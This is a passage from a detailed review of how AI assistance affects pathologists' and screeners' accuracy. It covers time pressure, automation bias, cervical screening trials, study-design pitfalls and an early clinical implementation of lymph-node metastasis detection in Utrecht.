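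Time pressure could weaken checking even if pathologists treat the AI no differently, because hurried pathologists find fewer tumours on their own. Pathologists missed most micrometastases under the simulated time limits mentioned earlier, which were part of CAMELYON16, a competition for tumour-finding software that ran from November 2015 to November 2016. For comparison with the software, the organisers had 11 pathologists, one of them still in training, examine 129 lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. Of these, 22 had macrometastases, 27 had only micrometastases and 80 had no metastases.

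The pathologists had a soft two-hour limit, which a pilot with four others had suggested was realistic. They took between 72 and 180 minutes. Another pathologist read the same slides with no time limit.

| | 11 pathologists, two-hour limit | One pathologist, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 2 hours (median) | About 30 hours |
| Time per slide | 56 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Sensitivity | 62.8% | 93.8% |
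| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Micrometastases found | 38.3% | 89% |

The hurried pathologists still found 92.9% of the macrometastases, but even the best of them missed 37% of the slides with only micrometastases. Specificity was almost the same with and without time pressure, so hurry was associated with more missed tumours but not with more false alarms. In the luggage experiment, too, having less time reduced accuracy more on bags with a weapon (by 9.4 points) than on bags without one (by 4.0 points).

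The gap can't be attributed to the time limit alone. The 11 pathologists used microscopes and only had to say whether a slide contained tumour. The other pathologist worked on a screen at high magnification and had to mark every deposit, which requires a thorough search. Differences in skill could also explain part of the gap, because the comparison is between 11 people and one.

Pathologists could not spend 14 minutes per slide in routine practice, so an ordinary pace is a more useful comparison. In the LYNA study, unassisted readers averaged about two minutes on slides with micrometastases or no tumour and found 83% of the micrometastases. The slides and readers were different, but the result suggests that much of the loss in sensitivity occurs as reading time falls from two minutes per slide to one.

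Suppose an AI fails to mark 50 out of 1,000 micrometastases. Pathologists would find about 42 of those 50 at the success rate of the unassisted LYNA readers, but about 19 at the rate of the hurried CAMELYON16 group. Both figures assume that the tumours the AI misses are no harder to find than the rest and that pathologists don't spend less time searching a slide because it has no marks, so the true numbers would probably be lower.

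### Why experiments on time pressure disagree

A common theory holds that time pressure adds to a person's mental load and so makes them rely more on automation, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite two conflicting studies. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey found that they relied on it less.

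In a related experiment, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task. Those with less time were more likely to depend on the automated aid. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect luggage X-rays. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure lowered performance only in people without the aid. The abstract reports these effects but doesn't report a fall in reliance, so the paper is weaker evidence for "less dependence" than it is usually taken to be. The 2021 luggage experiment found no sign that pressure changed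 dependence in either direction.

Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons why their results differ from Rice's. The earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and participants were more accurate without the aid than with it, so it made sense not to rely on it more.

A face-matching experiment supports this explanation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, decided whether both showed the same person, and then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the participants' first answers on 65.3%. Participants relied on the system more when they had less time, changing 17.7% of their answers after a 2-second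 view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. The advice also improved their accuracy most after the shortest view.

Some of the disagreement may also come from how researchers measure dependence. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a person ignores it and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. If hurry lowers the person's accuracy from 90% to 80%, their answers will match the aid's 74% of the time instead of 82%. A researcher who counts matches would wrongly conclude that pressure had reduced dependence.

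Now suppose the same person answers first, then sees the advice and gives way in half of all disagreements. Time pressure raises the share of changed answers from 9% to 13% because the person disagrees with the advice more often. A researcher who counts changed answers would conclude that time pressure had made the person more dependent on the advice, although they gave way in half of disagreements whether hurried or not. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their hurried participants had more opportunities to change an answer.

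For patient safety, the more important figure is how often people give up a right answer for a wrong one. On the face pairs that the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by 44.4% of its initial level after a 2-second view, 45.3% after 5 seconds and 31.1% after 10. The pattern suggests that hurry makes wrong advice more damaging, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two such pairs in each condition. The countdown experiment was limited in the same way, because a realistic AI makes too few errors to study easily.

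Participants who had guessed at first were also much more likely to switch to the system's wrong answer than those who had felt certain (33% of trials against 6.7%). Confidence was similar across the three viewing times, though, so lower confidence does not seem to explain the effect of hurry. As in the countdown experiment, people under pressure made more mistakes without feeling less certain.

On this evidence, pressure is most likely to increase dependence on the AI when the AI is clearly better than the hurried person and its output is hard to check, as in the search for micrometastases. A specialist grading a familiar cancer may not need the AI enough for pressure to make much difference.

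### Cervical screening

Cervical screening comes closer to real caseloads than any of these experiments. Screening staff traditionally search a whole slide of cells for signs of disease. In the 2000s, manufacturers offered devices that scan each slide, select the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells and present them in turn on an automated microscope.

*MAVARIC*, by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011), compares device-assisted with manual reading in a randomised trial of samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. A single large laboratory read a third of the slides by hand only. It read the other 48,271 both by hand and with one of two devices, following its ordinary procedures. The worse of the two results decided each woman's care, so a miss in the device-assisted reading did not on its own deprive anyone of treatment.

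The key outcome was CIN2+, which means cancer or abnormal tissue serious enough to need treatment. Kitchener and colleagues found that device-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, an absolute difference of 6.3 percentage points. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two sensitivities had an upper limit of 0.95, below the value of 1 for equal sensitivity. Specificity improved by 0.6%, too little to matter to patients.

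With the devices, staff could read an estimated 60% to 80% more slides per day, which means they spent 38% to 44% less time on each. The saving in the lymph node studies was smaller, at a fifth to a third.

A device can therefore lower sensitivity per slide while increasing the amount of disease found per working day. Suppose manual reading finds 79% of CIN2+ and device-assisted reading finds 73%, but the device allows about 1,700 slides to be read in the time it takes to read 1,000 by hand. If 1% of the women have CIN2+, manual reading would find about 8 of 10 cases and assisted reading about 12 of 17. The device would find more disease if the other 700 slides would otherwise go unread, but less if the laboratory has enough staff to read all 1,700 by hand. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing the device.

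The researchers reported that in most of the missed cases, the device had presented the abnormal cells, but the person looking at them had not recognised the abnormality. Staff also said they found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to read by hand. This may have contributed to the misses, as may the rarity of disease among the fields they saw.

The part of the system that worked without a human reader did better. One of the devices labelled 22% of slides as needing no further review, and those slides contained only 3.1% of the detected CIN2+. In routine screening samples alone, the figure was below 1%.

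More recent results are less discouraging. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of about 700,000 women, found that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive to CIN2+ than manual reading, with a negligible loss of specificity. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal results. The AI may have been accurate, but if the cytologists knew its results, automation bias could also explain the agreement.

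*Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* also describes a trial in which doctors did better with an AI. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of abnormal samples from normal ones, doctors alone scored 0.959, the AI alone 0.944, and doctors with the AI 0.995. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024) write in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* that computer-assisted and manual screening perform equally well overall, although results vary between studies. Assistance therefore does not inevitably reduce sensitivity, as it did in MAVARIC.

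### What carries over to newer AI

Like a modern AI that outlines tumour, the older devices replaced much of the reader's searching with judgments about selected places. They saved time because the reader did not search the rest. MAVARIC shows that this can lower sensitivity in a working laboratory even when the software finds the right cells.

Unlike an AI such as LYNA, the devices presented mostly normal fields from slide after slide, so being shown a field was little reason for alarm. Such an AI marks only areas it scores as suspicious and displays a confidence level, which should make a real tumour harder to dismiss. Pathologists also read whole cases and can order a stain, whereas the screeners in Manchester were sorting large numbers of samples for further attention.

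*Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* credits interactive screening systems with reducing fatigue and increasing throughput, but adds that the extra cases make it necessary to address new workload limits. A daily limit on slides per person may no longer reflect the work once a device selects what to look at. Someone reading a hundred slides then searches much less but still makes a hundred decisions, in a shorter time.

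A laboratory can't use MAVARIC to decide where to set such a limit. The study compared two ways of reading and did not assign staff to different daily totals, so it did not test whether they would have recognised more of the abnormal cells at a slower pace.

### From staff shortages to missed tumours

Because of staff shortages, laboratories are unlikely to spend the time AI saves on more careful reading. Olthof and colleagues present computer-assisted screening as a possible solution to a lack of capacity, and so assume that staff will use the saved time to read more slides.

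A 42% rise in a pathologist's workload, as in the American figures from 2007 to 2017, cuts the time available for each case by 30% if working hours stay the same. Assistance that saves between a fifth and a third of reading time would roughly make up for that, leaving little or no extra time to check the AI. The comparison is rough because reading slides is only part of a pathologist's work and the workload figures are almost a decade old.

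It is still an inference that pathologists accept more AI errors when their queue is longer. The hurried pathologists in CAMELYON16 had no AI, and the people in the luggage, face and simulated-tissue experiments were not pathologists. Pathologists with too many cases might check prompts less carefully, as the proposed mechanisms predict. They might also keep checking and let the queue grow, in which case patients would wait longer for a diagnosis, but the diagnosis would not necessarily be worse.

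## How study design changes the answer

Two teams could test the same AI, make no mistakes and still reach opposite conclusions because they chose different slides, showed the prompts at different moments or recruited different pathologists. Most of these choices have fairly predictable effects on the reported gains and losses.

### Case mix

In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, the stomach cancer study, 61 of the 80 slides contained tumour because the researchers wanted enough small deposits to count. The set included 24 slides with micrometastases. If 5% to 10% of slides had micrometastases, as Steiner and colleagues assume for breast cancer, an unselected set would need 240 to 480 slides to include that many, and six pathologists would have to read all of them twice.

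The drawback is that people search differently when they expect to find something. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. With rare targets, they become less willing to call an ambiguous spot a target, and they stop searching sooner. Lapses of attention don't fully explain the misses. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, whereas the target in older vigilance experiments appeared briefly and vanished.

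Experts also miss more abnormal cells when such cells are rare. In an experiment in Boston and South Wales, cytologists, who examine cell samples in cervical screening, judged photographs of cells. When half of the photographs showed abnormal cells, the Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal ones. When only a few per cent did, they missed 30%. In South Wales, with different photographs, misses rose from 27% to 42%.

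In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists in a working clinic. They spread the additions over nine months so that cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

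The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. For example, only one radiologist read each case in the clinic. But low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because radiologists in the clinic believed that patients were waiting for a result and so had more reason to be careful.

The extra finds in the laboratory probably came with more false alarms. The false alarm rate was 27% there and 20% in the clinic, although chance could explain that difference. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a clearer case, in a search task that simulated breast screening. Adding fake targets made people find more of the real ones, but their false alarms almost tripled, and they became no better at telling targets from harmless images.

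In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms from the clinic in an enriched laboratory set. They performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. In the study by Evans and colleagues, by contrast, readers had higher sensitivity and specificity combined in the laboratory. An enriched laboratory session therefore changes how experts read, but the two studies' results conflict on whether it makes them better or worse overall.

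A crossover study can fairly compare reading with and without AI on its own slides, but the result may not hold in a hospital, where tumours are rarer. Unassisted pathologists who expect tumour on most slides will probably miss fewer tumours than they would in routine work, so the AI has less to add. The same expectation keeps them searching where the AI has marked nothing, so the study will also underestimate omission errors. When tumours are rare, even correct marks could help less, if pathologists see mostly false alarms and begin to dismiss the AI's marks. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, examined the drawbacks of computer marks on mammograms when cancers are rare, after several large studies had found that such marks did not improve breast cancer detection.

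Studies are more likely to overestimate commission errors. When three-quarters of the slides contain tumour, the AI's marks are nearly always right, and accepting them is sensible. The stomach cancer researchers think this is why their pathologists tended to accept the AI's false alarms, and they expect fewer such errors in practice. They may be right, but a natural mix also contains many more healthy slides that can produce false alarms. The routine mix used earlier for breast cancer had 75 negative slides, 8 with micrometastases and 17 with macrometastases. With that mix and the stomach study's accuracy rates, assistance would add about 1.2 correct readings per 100 slides and cause about 7.2 extra false positives. In the study itself, it added 43 correct readings and lost 11.

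This calculation is based on very few healthy slides, and a false positive that an extra stain can correct is less serious than a missed tumour. But even if the rate of extra false positives were half as high with a natural mix of slides, they would outnumber the extra tumours found by about three to one.

Case mix also changes what a suggested diagnosis means. Kiani and colleagues used 40 slides of each liver cancer, but hepatocellular carcinoma makes up about 70% of cancers arising in the liver and cholangiocarcinoma about 15%. Suppose the AI were right 84.2% of the time on both. In the study, 84% of its cholangiocarcinoma suggestions would be correct. Among the two cancers in their natural proportions, the figure would be

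$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.842}{0.15 \times 0.842 + 0.70 \times 0.158} \approx 0.53.$$

A pathologist who learned to trust that suggestion in the experiment would be wrong to trust it as much at work. Case difficulty matters as well as proportions. Kiani and colleagues complain that most studies don't say how many of their cases were easy, an omission that can make an AI look more useful than it will be on hard cases.

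### The AI's own accuracy

The benefit of assistance depends on the AI's sensitivity and on two habits of the reader. If $s$ is the share of tumours that the AI marks, $a$ is the share of those that the reader accepts, and $u$ is the share of unmarked tumours that the reader still finds, then

$$\text{assisted sensitivity} = s \times a + (1 - s) \times u.$$

Suppose pathologists find 83% of tumours unassisted and accept 97% of an AI's correct marks. The table shows their assisted sensitivity with a good AI and a mediocre one. All values are invented.

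| AI's sensitivity | Readers find 60% of unmarked tumours | Readers find 20% of unmarked tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A large lapse in searching reduces the gain from the better AI by two percentage points, leaving most of it intact, but turns a seven-point gain from the weaker AI into a one-point loss. A team that tests an excellent AI can therefore correctly report that assistance helps, while a hospital whose scanner or patients make the same AI less accurate may still get no benefit.

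The AI's break-even sensitivity is $(0.83 - u)/(0.97 - u)$, where $u$ is the share of unmarked tumours that readers find. It is 62% if readers find 60% of unmarked tumours and 82% if they find 20%. This calculation covers only missed tumours, whereas the liver AI's break-even point included every kind of error.

Few experiments have measured $u$. In one breast-screening experiment, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that their median sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when the AI had not flagged them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Setting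 $u$ to 39% in the formula gives a break-even sensitivity of about 76%. The experiment was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the 39% is only a rough guide, even for mammograms.

In the LYNA study, the AI marked every slide with metastasis, so $1 - s$ was zero at the slide level and $u$ dropped out of the formula.

Acceptance of correct marks matters more than $u$ when the AI's sensitivity is high. If that sensitivity is 95% and acceptance falls from 97% to 85%, assisted sensitivity falls by about 11 percentage points. Kitchener and colleagues found this kind of loss in cervical screening.

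Researchers also influence $s$ when they choose a threshold, the score above which the AI marks something. Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, describe software for stomach biopsies that lets the pathologist switch between three overlays. The most inclusive overlay combines two algorithms. The strictest uses a high threshold to mark only the most suspicious tissue. Their most experienced pathologist tested the overlays on 98 malignant and 92 benign samples, both zoomed out and zoomed in:

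| Overlay and view | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Most inclusive, zoomed out | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Most inclusive, zoomed in | 98.0% | 79.7% |
| Strictest, zoomed out | 87.8% | 100% |
| Strictest, zoomed in | 91.8% | 100% |

A reader study with only the strict overlay would probably find few commission errors, and one with only the inclusive overlay would find more. The paper also concludes from the strict overlay's perfect specificity that a negative output means there is no malignancy, which is dangerous. Perfect specificity means that a mark can be trusted, but a blank overlay is much less reassuring. The strict overlay was blank, or its marks were too small to notice, on 12 of the 98 malignant samples when zoomed out and 8 when zoomed in, and a pathologist who believed the paper's conclusion would stop searching those samples.

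The test samples came from a hospital that supplied no training data for the AI, which makes the test more demanding. But Taniyama and colleagues also used samples from that hospital to set the thresholds. The same thresholds might work less well at another hospital with different stains or scanners.

### The number of AI errors

A good AI makes few errors, so a study of it gives pathologists few chances to show how they handle them. Suppose an AI errs on three slides, six pathologists read each one, and none of them follows the AI. A report that nobody accepted wrong advice in 18 readings sounds reassuring. But if pathologists accept wrong advice at a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no acceptance in 18 independent readings is $(1-p)^{18}$. This stays above 5% until

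$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 0.15.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

Even that is optimistic, because six readings of one slide are not independent. If the wrong mark falls on tissue that looks nothing like tumour, all six pathologists will dismiss it, and if it falls on a convincing imitation, most of them may accept it. The stomach cancer study shows how strong this clustering can be: three slides accounted for 16 of the 17 errors that false alarms caused. Statisticians allow for clustering by dividing the number of readings by

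$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of readers per slide and $\rho$ measures how alike their responses to the same slide are, from 0 to 1. With six readers and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 18 readings are worth about five independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 15% to 44%. If all six readers always responded alike, the study would have only three independent results, and the limit would be 63%.

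To show that pathologists accept fewer than 5% of wrong prompts, researchers would need 59 independent readings of wrong prompts with no acceptances. If the AI errs on 5% of slides and each slide is read once, that takes about 1,180 slides. Adding readers is a poor substitute for adding slides, because extra readers judge the same few errors and provide little new information.

A less accurate AI makes the harm easier to measure. Kiani and colleagues could estimate the effect of wrong predictions because their AI was wrong on about one reading in six, which left 278 readings to analyse, half of them assisted. Sánchez observes that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so a lack of strong evidence of harm does not show that the AI is safe. One author selected the studies for his narrative review, but the arithmetic supports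 this point, because the effect of wrong advice can be measured only on the readings where the AI is wrong.

### Reading order and washout

Taniyama and colleagues tested their stomach biopsy software as a second reader. Five pathologists classified 199 samples on a five-point scale from benign to malignant, first alone and then immediately again with the AI's overlays. Average sensitivity rose from 92.0% to 93.0%, and specificity fell from 94.7% to 94.3%. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.091 and p = 0.315), although they write in the abstract that assistance was "associated with an improvement in diagnostic sensitivity". With the AI, the pathologists recognised malignancy in five more of the 500 readings of malignant samples and wrongly called benign samples malignant in about two more readings.

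One advantage of this design is precision. Pathologists who answer again within minutes are unlikely to change their first answer for no reason, which removes most of the ordinary inconsistency between readings. Suppose they gain five correct answers on balance with AI. If only five answers changed, all for the better, a sign test gives p = 0.06. If 25 changed for the better and 20 for the worse, the gain is still five, but p is about 0.55. Crossover studies, such as the 2020 Paige study, produce more changes in both directions because weeks pass between readings.

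In the second-reader design, the AI's marks appear only after the pathologist's first search, so they cannot shorten that search or easily cause omission errors like those in the eye-tracking experiment. Pathologists may also be reluctant to change a first answer. The inclusive overlay covered nearly all of the malignant samples, yet the pathologists corrected a net total of only five of about 40 misses.

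Stubbornness isn't the only explanation for that, because some of the misses were errors of judgement about tissue the pathologist had evidently seen. One pathologist classified a well-differentiated cancer as a benign adenoma, and two classified degenerating lymphoma cells as benign. A coloured overlay marks such tissue but doesn't show why it is malignant. In two common cancer types, most of the misses were on samples where cancer filled less than 30% of the tissue, and the second reading did improve sensitivity on those samples.

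A second look can help even without AI. No group in the biopsy study looked again with the overlays switched off, so some of the small gain may come from the extra look. Pathologists who know they will get a second chance may also be less careful the first time, which would exaggerate the benefit. Taniyama and colleagues say they reduced recall and anchoring by training the readers beforehand. Training may have helped with anchoring, but readers would still remember a sample from one answer to the next, and this design doesn't rely on them forgetting it.

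A crossover depends on forgetting. The usual worry is that a short washout flatters the AI, but in a balanced crossover it should mostly hide the AI's effect, good or bad. Suppose the reader remembers a share $m$ of the slides and simply repeats the earlier answer on them. Half of the remembered answers date from assisted readings and half from unassisted ones, so the measured difference shrinks to

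$$(1 - m) \times \text{true difference}.$$

If pathologists remembered one slide in ten, a true gain of eight points would be measured as 7.2. Memory would therefore change a study's conclusion only if they still remembered a much larger share of the slides after the washout period.

Memory is a bigger problem when every reader starts without AI, as in the tumour cell experiment, because practice then helps only the assisted readings. The stomach cancer researchers guarded against this both within and between sessions. They divided the 80 slides into four blocks of 20. Half the pathologists read the blocks in the order assisted, unassisted, unassisted, assisted, and the other half did the reverse. Growing fatigue or familiarity would affect both kinds of reading about equally.

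The crossover design is more relevant for a product that shows its marks from the start, because it lets the AI influence the pathologist's search. The same-session design suits second-reader products. A company that tested its AI as a second reader but sold it for concurrent use would have little evidence about the product's main risk.

### Real and staged errors

Researchers can add AI errors to a study by inventing them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

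| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment produced 324 readings with wrong advice, compared with 120 in the lung study by Guo and colleagues. Experience helped, especially when the suggestion overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

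The gaps in the table are larger than the harm done by wrong advice. Each gap is the difference between results on mammograms with right suggestions and results on those with wrong ones, so it also includes the help that right suggestions gave. Isolating the harm would require knowing how often the radiologists rated the same 12 mammograms correctly with no suggestion. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a wrong decision about the patient, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

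Sánchez accepts that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not that it measures how large the effect is in practice. His main objection is that the system was wrong on 12 of 40 cases, far more often than AI in clinical use. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Readers who notice frequent errors should become more suspicious, which would reduce the harm per error, but the ten correct suggestions at the start probably made them less suspicious.

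A real AI tends to fail on difficult images that people also get wrong, as in the lung study. An experimenter can instead attach a wrong suggestion to an image that most readers would have judged correctly, so the advice can turn more right answers into wrong ones. Staged errors like these are therefore better for studying why people follow bad advice, while a real AI's errors are better for estimating how many patients it would harm.

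The eye-tracking experiment deliberately included many cases on which the AI had erred. A set like this gives researchers enough errors to analyse without inventing any, but average accuracy on it is not the accuracy to expect in a clinic.

### Clinical information and time

In the studies of liver tumours and stomach biopsies, the pathologists had no clinical information about the patient. This makes readings with and without the AI easier to compare, since only the AI differs. But with less evidence to weigh against the AI's suggestion, pathologists will probably rely on it more, so a study will exaggerate the AI's benefit when it is right and its harm when it is wrong.

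The stomach cancer team deliberately set no strict time limit, because they thought time pressure might make pathologists rely more on the AI. They allowed two or three days for 80 slides and told the pathologists to put accuracy first. This was a reasonable way to test the AI under good conditions, but it removed the pressure under which critics expect the most harm. Specificity fell even without a strict limit, so time pressure can't explain the drop.

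The pathologists also knew that the researchers were timing them. Knowing this may make people hurry or take more care than usual, and the effect may differ with and without AI. For example, a reader who wants to look quick can easily do so by accepting the answer the AI displays.

### Reference diagnoses, readers and sponsors

A study can count an error only if its reference diagnosis reveals it. If the experts who set the reference use the AI, they may miss some of the tumours it misses. Suppose a set of slides has 100 tumours, the AI marks 90, and experts working with its marks overlook four of the other ten. The reference then contains 96 tumours, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 94% instead of 90%. The study also leaves the four missing tumours out of its count of omission errors, because it scores those slides as healthy. Vazzano and colleagues used their app's map when setting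 the reference, although they also had an extra stain to correct it.

The stomach cancer team had a pathologist confirm each slide with IHC, which is a much stronger reference. In a pilot in the same paper, three pathologists reviewed 48 lymph nodes on which experts had disagreed, this time with the AI, and overall 42.4% of the earlier labels changed. The changes brought the labels closer to a reference based on IHC. Without that independent reference, the researchers would have known only that the pathologists now agreed more with the AI.

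Experts who set the reference diagnosis can make the same errors as the AI even if they don't see its output. The three pathologists who marked the malignant areas in the training images for the stomach biopsy AI also settled the reference diagnosis in difficult cases. If they habitually mistake a certain malignant pattern for a benign one, the AI will have learned to do the same, and the study will count the shared error as correct.

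Readers can also be too close to the project. The initials of all six readers in the stomach cancer study match names on its author list, and three of the six had labelled slides for the project and taken part in the pilot. Such readers know the software and want it to succeed, so they may accept its marks more readily than outside readers would. They may also know its weaknesses, though they still went wrong on the three misleading slides. Evans and colleagues chose their six laboratory readers by availability, without knowing how they had performed in the clinic, which is a better way to avoid a flattering sample.

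Many of the favourable studies come from companies that make the tools, including Google, Paige and aetherAI. The stomach biopsy paper declares no competing interests, yet it lists an affiliation with Evident Corporation, whose scanner produced the images. The German Ministry of Health funded the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who were looking for harm. Funding of either kind is more likely to influence a study's design than to falsify its counts. It can affect whether researchers test the AI on its best tissue, how they define an error and whether they analyse the AI's mistakes separately. Publishing a plan that fixes those decisions before the first reading would protect against this influence better than disclosing the funding afterwards.

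### What studies need to report

The most important facts about each reading of a slide are whether the pathologist was right without the AI, whether the AI was right, and whether the pathologist was right with the AI. These give eight possible combinations. If a paper reported the count for each one, anyone could calculate the average gain, the negative and positive consultations, and the share of correct judgments that wrong advice overturned. The stomach cancer researchers went some way towards this by publishing each pathologist's node counts and reading time for every slide.

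Checking the claims of both supporters and critics would take the following information:

- The eight counts, for each reader and each slide, so that clustering is visible.
- The number of slides of each type and difficulty, alongside the mix in the hospital's routine work.
- The AI's sensitivity and specificity on the study's own slides, at the threshold that the readers used.
- The share of correct marks that readers accepted, and the share of unmarked tumours that they found with and without the AI.
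- The order of the readings, the length of the washout, and how often readers changed their answers when they repeated a reading without AI.
- Mean and median reading times for each type of slide, any time limit, and what the researchers told readers about speed.
- The clinical information and extra stains available to the readers.
- Who set the reference diagnosis and whether they had seen the AI's output, who the readers were, and what ties either group had to the developer or sponsor.

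## Whether the gains hold in routine practice

Since 2022, hospitals in the Netherlands and England have let pathologists use AI on patients' slides and recorded what changed. Unlike readers in an experiment, these pathologists know the patient's history, can order extra stains and are responsible for the report. But nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice*, pathologists in Utrecht describe this as a major challenge for trials. For finding tumour, a laboratory can check the diagnosis by performing IHC on every case that looks tumour-free, but this doesn't work for grading.

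### Lymph nodes in Utrecht

*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest trial of this kind, CONFIDENT-B, which ran at one Dutch university hospital from September 2022 to May 2023. The trial covered sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that fluid from a breast tumour drains into. If these are free of cancer, the surgeon can usually leave the other lymph nodes in place. Each specimen contained all the sentinel nodes from one side of the body and took up about nine slides.

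The hospital alternated every two weeks between reading with Visiopharm's app and reading without it. Its expert breast pathologists read 100 specimens with the app and 90 without. The trial was not randomised, because the pathologists thought switching from case to case would be impractical in a busy department. With or without the app, the laboratory performed IHC whenever a pathologist saw no tumour in the ordinary stain. The table shows how many metastases the pathologists found before IHC.

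| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 (27.3%) |
| Micrometastases | 7 of 14 (50.0%) | 8 of 10 (80.0%) |
| Macrometastases | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| All | 19 of 34 (55.9%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |

The main endpoint was the share of metastases that pathologists needed IHC to find. Because the laboratory used IHC on every specimen that looked clear, this is the share they missed in the ordinary stain. They missed 44% without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of 0.907 (confidence interval 0.467 to 1.654), so the raw result shows no clear difference. Adjusted for the size of the metastases, the ratio was 0.680 (0.347 to 0.878).

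The adjustment is reasonable, because the weeks with AI happened to include far fewer large, easy-to-find metastases. If both groups had had the trial's overall mix of sizes, pathologists would have found about 47% of metastases without AI and 70% with it. The evidence is still weak, since a standard test comparing the groups within each size category gives p = 0.035, or 0.08 with a common correction for small counts.

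Pathologists saw no tumour in 85 of the 100 specimens they read with AI and 71 of the 90 they read without it. IHC was therefore needed slightly more often with AI, contrary to the paper's passage on saved time, so the result also doesn't mean that the laboratory stained a smaller share of specimens. The reported saving of about €3,000, or about 9% of the cost of stains, is an estimate of how much more the laboratory would have spent without AI. Companies suggested a price of €1 to €3 per image, or roughly €900 to €2,700 per 100 specimens, which would use up much of the €1,500 to €3,500 that van Dooijeweert and colleagues expect a laboratory to save on stains.

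### Why the sensitivities are so low

Unassisted pathologists found 83% of micrometastases in the LYNA study and 50% in the Utrecht trial. The reference diagnosis explains some of the gap. The laboratory performed IHC on a neighbouring slice of tissue, so a deposit that was obvious on the IHC slice could be barely visible in the ordinary stain. Isolated tumour cells also made up almost a third of the metastases in the Utrecht trial, while the LYNA study did not score them.

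The pathologists also worked under different conditions. They read consecutive specimens, about two-thirds of which contained no tumour, whereas an enriched case set encourages people to keep searching. They knew that IHC would follow if they found nothing, so a miss in the ordinary stain had little consequence. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues suggest that pathologists might search more diligently without this backup.

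IHC revealed the 25 metastases that pathologists had not already found, 15 in the group without AI and 10 in the group with it, so a sensitivity of 56% or 60% does not mean that four in ten patients with metastases got a wrong report.

### Two seconds per mark

A researcher with a stopwatch timed 27 readings by two pathologists, one of whom did 23 of them. Mean time per specimen was 6 minutes 4 seconds without AI and 3 minutes 41 seconds with it, although the specimens read with AI had more slides (11.7 on average, compared with 7.5). This is a larger saving than in most reader studies, but van Dooijeweert and colleagues advise caution because there were few measurements and the pathologists knew that IHC would follow.

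The app produced about ten false marks per slide, most of them in yellow, its lowest level of suspicion. At that rate, a timed specimen would have had over 120 false marks, leaving less than two seconds for each. The pathologists said they checked every mark unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. IHC revealed the two micrometastases missed with AI. One pathologist overlooked the first even though the app had outlined it in yellow and orange. The second lay in tissue burnt during surgery, and the app had not marked it.

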